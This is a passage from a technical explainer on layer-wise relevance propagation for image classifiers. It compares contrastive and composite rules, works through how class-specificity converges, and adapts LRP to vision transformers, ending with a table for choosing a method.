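Reversing the weights also works for hidden neurons, which have no obvious alternatives to contrast them with. For a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a toyshop, ordinary LRP gave almost the same map for eight neurons in the first dense layer. The contrastive maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Masking the patch highlighted for one neuron usually lowered that neuron's activation more than the others', so the differences between the maps weren't only visual.

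The softmax-gradient paper used the same masking test and repeated it for the class with the second-highest probability, which is often the class of a less prominent object. Softmax-gradient LRP lowered that class's probability most at all five patch sizes, from 1 to 9 pixels wide. With ordinary LRP, masking the most relevant patch made the second class more probable, as expected if the patch lay on the main object. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a coarse class map with Guided Backpropagation, did worse than contrastive LRP in this second-class test, but for the true class it slightly beat softmax-gradient LRP at patches of 5 pixels and above.

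In a pointing test on 50,000 images, softmax-gradient LRP put more of its relevant pixels inside the object's bounding box than the other LRP methods. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate than softmax-gradient LRP when the test counted fewer than 67% of the positive pixels. Softmax-gradient maps were poor when the object filled the image, or when it was so minor that the relevance of competing classes overwhelmed it. On InceptionV3, all the LRP maps were very sparse.

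Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, re-examined a closely related method that Wang and Wang had proposed in 2022. That method, class-contrastive backpropagation, subtracts a weighted average of the rivals' maps from the target's map:

φ_t − Σ_s α_s φ_s, with α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t)

The weights are the same as in the safer version of the softmax-gradient start. Wang and Wang applied them to gradients and Grad-CAM, not to LRP, so the review tests the weighting but not relevance propagation.

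Eriksson and colleagues confirmed the main results on a VGG-16 network trained to recognise bird species. They chose images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, and blurred every region except those with positive values in the map. Counting only the top two classes, the second class's average probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM maps and to 0.759 with contrastive ones.

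The advantage disappeared when one class dominated. In images whose second most likely class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions left the top class with a probability of 0.981 with ordinary maps and 0.979 with contrastive ones. Contrast is therefore most useful when more than one class has a substantial probability. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that it could also help in comparing the wrong class with the right one after a confident mistake.

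They could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps and found an error in one equation and a wrong setting in the paper. They also point out that a map computed from the probability will naturally do well on tests that measure the probability. The same objection applies to the masking results for softmax-gradient LRP.

### Whether a small difference is enough

Sixt and colleagues examined contrastive LRP and contrastive excitation backpropagation and concluded that the underlying convergence remained, because neither method changes the matrices below the last layer. They argue that adding more dense layers would make the maps insensitive to the class again.

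A user who only wants to know which animal raised the score could reply that a faint difference is enough, as long as it falls on the zebra. The rules are linear, so subtracting the shared part doesn't distort what is left.

Whether it is in the right place depends on how the layers shrink it. Consider a strip of image with a left, a middle and a right position, and suppose every layer uses the matrix

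M = [[0.65, 0.3, 0.05], [0.3, 0.4, 0.3], [0.05, 0.3, 0.65]]

The evidence for class A is on the left, for B in the middle, and for C on the right. The table shows two contrasts at successive layers down the network.

| Layers passed | A minus B | B minus C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) |
| 1 | (0.35, −0.10, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.10, −0.35) |
| 2 | (0.185, −0.010, −0.175) | (0.175, 0.010, −0.185) |
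| 3 | (0.109, −0.001, −0.108) | (0.108, 0.001, −0.109) |

After three layers, the two contrasts are almost identical. The map for B against C highlights the left position, which contains no evidence for either class. Subtraction removes the pattern that all classes share, but the remaining differences then converge on the pattern that the layers shrink most slowly, which in this example is the contrast between left and right.

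I constructed the matrix to make the problem visible, and the zebra photographs show that real networks can do better. But the example shows that a clear contrastive map can still be wrong. It also suggests that contrast should separate two animals on opposite sides of an image more reliably than two that overlap, because broad differences between distant parts of an image tend to survive longest.

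Comparing the maps for two classes can't detect this error. When only two classes are contrasted, each map is exactly the negative of the other before clipping, so the method always passes. A better test uses photographs with several known objects and checks whether the positive relevance falls on the right one. Another is to mask the pixels with positive relevance and check whether the target class's score drops more than the rival's.

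Subtracting two nearly equal maps also makes rounding errors larger relative to the result. Suppose a pixel has a relevance of 0.5003 for one class and 0.5001 for the other, and each value could be wrong by 0.0001. The difference is 0.0002, but it could also be wrong by 0.0002. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the median cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.999999 differ by only 0.14% of their length. A colour scale fitted to the difference would also magnify any rounding errors in it.

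Sending the positive and negative starting values down together in a single pass is more accurate than computing two maps and subtracting them. With the earlier matrix [[0.7, 0.3], [0.3, 0.7]] and three significant digits throughout, subtracting the separate results after five layers gives 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.010, while the exact difference is 0.01024. A single pass starting from (1, −1) gives 0.0102. The error falls from 2.3% to 0.4% because the numbers rounded at each layer are smaller.

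A user can test for rounding errors by repeating the calculation in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits. If the pattern changes, the single-precision map was mostly noise. The user should also report, next to the picture, the size of the contrastive map relative to the ordinary one.

*EVO-LRP* (2025), which searches automatically for good LRP settings, still uses subtraction. It subtracts a map for all classes together from the single-class map to remove the shared background, then clips the highest and lowest 1% of values. Clipping reduces the influence of stray pixels but doesn't test whether the remaining pattern is in the right place.

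### Different rules for different layers

The other repair delays the convergence instead of subtracting its result. A composite rule keeps signed contributions near the output and uses smoother rules further down. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe the usual arrangement:

1. LRP-0, or LRP-ε with a small ε, in the dense layers.
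2. LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, with α = 1 (the z⁺-rule) or α = 2.
3. Optionally, the zᴮ-rule or the flat rule in the lowest layer. The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs.

Using signed rules in the dense layers and smoother rules in the convolutional layers below takes one backward pass, like ordinary LRP. The signed rules prevent the dense layers from averaging the classes together, and the smoother rules avoid the noise that LRP-0 would produce in a deep stack of convolutions.

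Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of a map's positive relevance lay inside the object's bounding box. They used CaffeNet on about 10,000 Pascal VOC images, with a separate map for each of roughly 15,000 image-class pairs. They also used VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the table, small objects are those whose boxes cover at most a quarter of the image.

| Rules | VOC, small objects | VOC, all | ImageNet, small objects | ImageNet, all |
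|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance spread evenly | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.128 | 0.547 |
| z⁺ everywhere | 0.163 | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.699 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 0.236 | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 |
| Composite, z⁺ in convolutions | 0.306 | 0.539 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 2 in convolutions, flat lowest layer | 0.307 | 0.532 | 0.397 | 0.714 |

The VOC columns measure class specificity most directly, because the images often contain several kinds of object and the test covers each of them. Replacing the z⁺-rule only in the dense layers nearly doubled the share for small objects, from 0.163 to 0.306. On ImageNet, where each photograph has one labelled class, the same change slightly lowered the share for all objects. This fits the idea that the composite mainly helps to distinguish between objects.

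These measurements assume that the networks relied on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings, and found that covering the object lowered the class score more. Their ImageNet results give two different sets of values for α = 2 without a composite, so they don't show how well that rule did when applied throughout the network.

Sixt and colleagues tested the composite with their own measures. On VGG-16, cosine similarity stayed low through the dense layers and began to rise as soon as the composite switched to LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. Randomising the network's weights changed the maps, but mostly by making different areas brighter or darker.

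The structure of VGG-16 explains this. Its convolutions pass a grid of 7 × 7 positions to the first dense layer, with 512 channels at each position. LRP-0 can give these positions different relevance for different classes. Below them, the z⁺-rule makes the channels at each position converge, so that position p sends down almost the same pattern of pixels, c_p, whatever it receives. The finished map is then approximately

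R(pixel) ≈ Σ_p s_p · c_p(pixel)

where only the 49 brightness values s_p depend on the class. They can be negative, so a dog's whole region can turn blue in the cat map. But if a cat's ear and its collar lie under the same position, their relative brightness stays the same for every class. The fine outlines in a composite map may look like evidence about the ear, although the class affected only the wider region around it.

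One alternative in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' examples applies the flat rule in every convolutional and pooling layer. It produces a coarse patch over the cat or the dog, without fine outlines that could mislead a viewer.

ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, so LRP-0 can preserve the signs only there. That layer follows an average over the 7 × 7 positions, which gives every position the same gradient, so two positions can differ in relevance only if their activations differ. The convolutions below then mix the positions, and Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not remove the convergence across the image.

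For a ResNet, the signed rules would have to extend to lower layers. LRP-γ with a small γ is one way to do this, but it makes the maps noisier. RSP instead removes conflicting relevance at every layer. A user who only needs a location can stop the propagation at the last convolutional layer and enlarge its relevance to the size of the image.

Contrast can be combined with a composite rule, but the starting values from the softmax gradient need to be changed. LRP-0 divides by the class score, so a rival class with a score near zero produces huge relevance values. For example, if a rival has contributions of 5 and −4.99, its score is 0.01, and LRP-0 turns a starting relevance of −0.1 into −50 and 49.9. Multiplying each class's starting value by its score prevents this, giving −0.5 and 0.499 instead. The penultimate layer's relevance is then its activations times the gradient of the target's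 probability, as in class-contrastive backpropagation.

### Vision transformers and current software

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then replace each token with a weighted mix of information from all tokens, and the weights depend on the picture.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) identifies two operations that the older LRP rules do not cover. One is multiplying two activations, such as an attention weight and the information it selects. The other is layer normalisation, which rescales each token by its own statistics.

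*Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two main ways to handle attention and normalisation. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP) treats the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants, so relevance follows only the information that the tokens exchanged. AttnLRP also passes relevance through the calculation of the attention weights. A CP-LRP map can therefore show which patches supplied the evidence, but not why the network attended to them.

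*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared how AttnLRP and CP-LRP treat attention. AttnLRP kept only 0.29 of the relevance, while CP-LRP kept 0.82. That is a reason to choose CP-LRP for a map that shows shares of the score. However, AttnLRP located objects better on a standard vision transformer, so it may be preferable for finding an object. Neither result shows how much a map changes when the user asks about another class.

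The choice of rules is still unsettled in other ways. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) found that AttnLRP left out the relevance of positional encodings, the numbers that encode each patch's position in the image. Maps made only from the relevance of these encodings did about as well as AttnLRP and covered whole objects instead of a few patches.

Layer normalisation can make a map fail without an error message. Its output stays the same when all its inputs double, so multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives zero. To avoid this, the code has to treat the layer's mean and variance as constants. Nishankar and colleagues found that the usual software fix misses some network classes in timm, a widely used library of vision models. Their program stops if any normalisation layer runs without its rule. A map with zero total relevance can still peak on the object, so a pointing test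 wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Current software also differs in details that can change a map:

- The composite called LRP-α2β1 in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) uses α = 2 and β = 1 only in convolutional layers, with LRP-ε in dense ones. Another composite on its list, designed for relation networks, uses the z⁺-rule in both, which brings back the original problem.
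- Nishankar and colleagues use LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 in most layers, but 0.05 in the convolutions of one family of networks. They build on LXT, a package that computes relevance through modified gradients.
- *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) uses the Zennit package to explain a Swin transformer, which restricts attention to small windows. It divides relevance equally at skip connections, whereas Nishankar and colleagues share it according to each branch's contribution.

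To reproduce a map, the user therefore needs the rule for each type of layer, including skip connections and normalisation, and not just the method's name.

The conservation check and the two-object comparison carry over from convolutional networks, with the same limits. Contrast also works with other architectures. Eriksson and colleagues tried it on a vision transformer trained to recognise food. Grad-CAM mostly gave meaningless maps, but a method that follows gradient-weighted attention from layer to layer separated the rice from the noodles in one photograph. Starting from the probability made the separation clearer when the two classes were about equally likely. They showed selected examples and reported no measurements.

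The z⁺-rule carries over badly to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that borrows from transformer design. Gibaru and Nyiri found that it lost a median of 45% of the score at skip connections where both contributions were negative, because neither branch could receive positive relevance. Adding a fallback for this case restored conservation.

The proof of rank-one convergence also doesn't apply when the rules use signed contributions. This makes insensitivity to class less certain in a transformer but doesn't rule it out. Attention weights are never negative and can mix the whole image in one layer, as a dense layer does, although skip connections help keep the patches separate. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* makes the map depend on the class by combining relevance with attention gradients at each layer. The 2026 review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable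 Computer Vision* describes the resulting maps as class-specific and says their main limitation is the need for careful bookkeeping inside the network.

### Choosing a repair

| Network | Question | Reasonable first choice | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-style, several dense layers | Which object supports this class? | Composite rule | Read regions, not fine outlines |
| VGG-style, several dense layers | Why this class and not a close rival? | Softmax-gradient start | Positive relevance falls on the right object |
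| VGG-style, several dense layers | What distinguishes two hidden neurons? | Contrastive LRP with reversed weights | Masking each patch affects the right neuron |
| ResNet-style, one dense layer | Where is the evidence for this class? | Grad-CAM, or relevance at the last convolutional layer | Two objects in one photograph |
| ResNet-style, one dense layer | Which pixels matter for this class? | LRP-γ with a small γ in the convolutions | Noise, and similarity between classes |
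| Vision transformer | How much of the score came from each patch? | CP-LRP | Total relevance at every layer |
| Vision transformer | Where is the object? | AttnLRP, or attention weighted by gradients | Two objects in one photograph |
| Any, with two likely classes | What separates them? | A start based on the class probabilities | Repeat in double precision |
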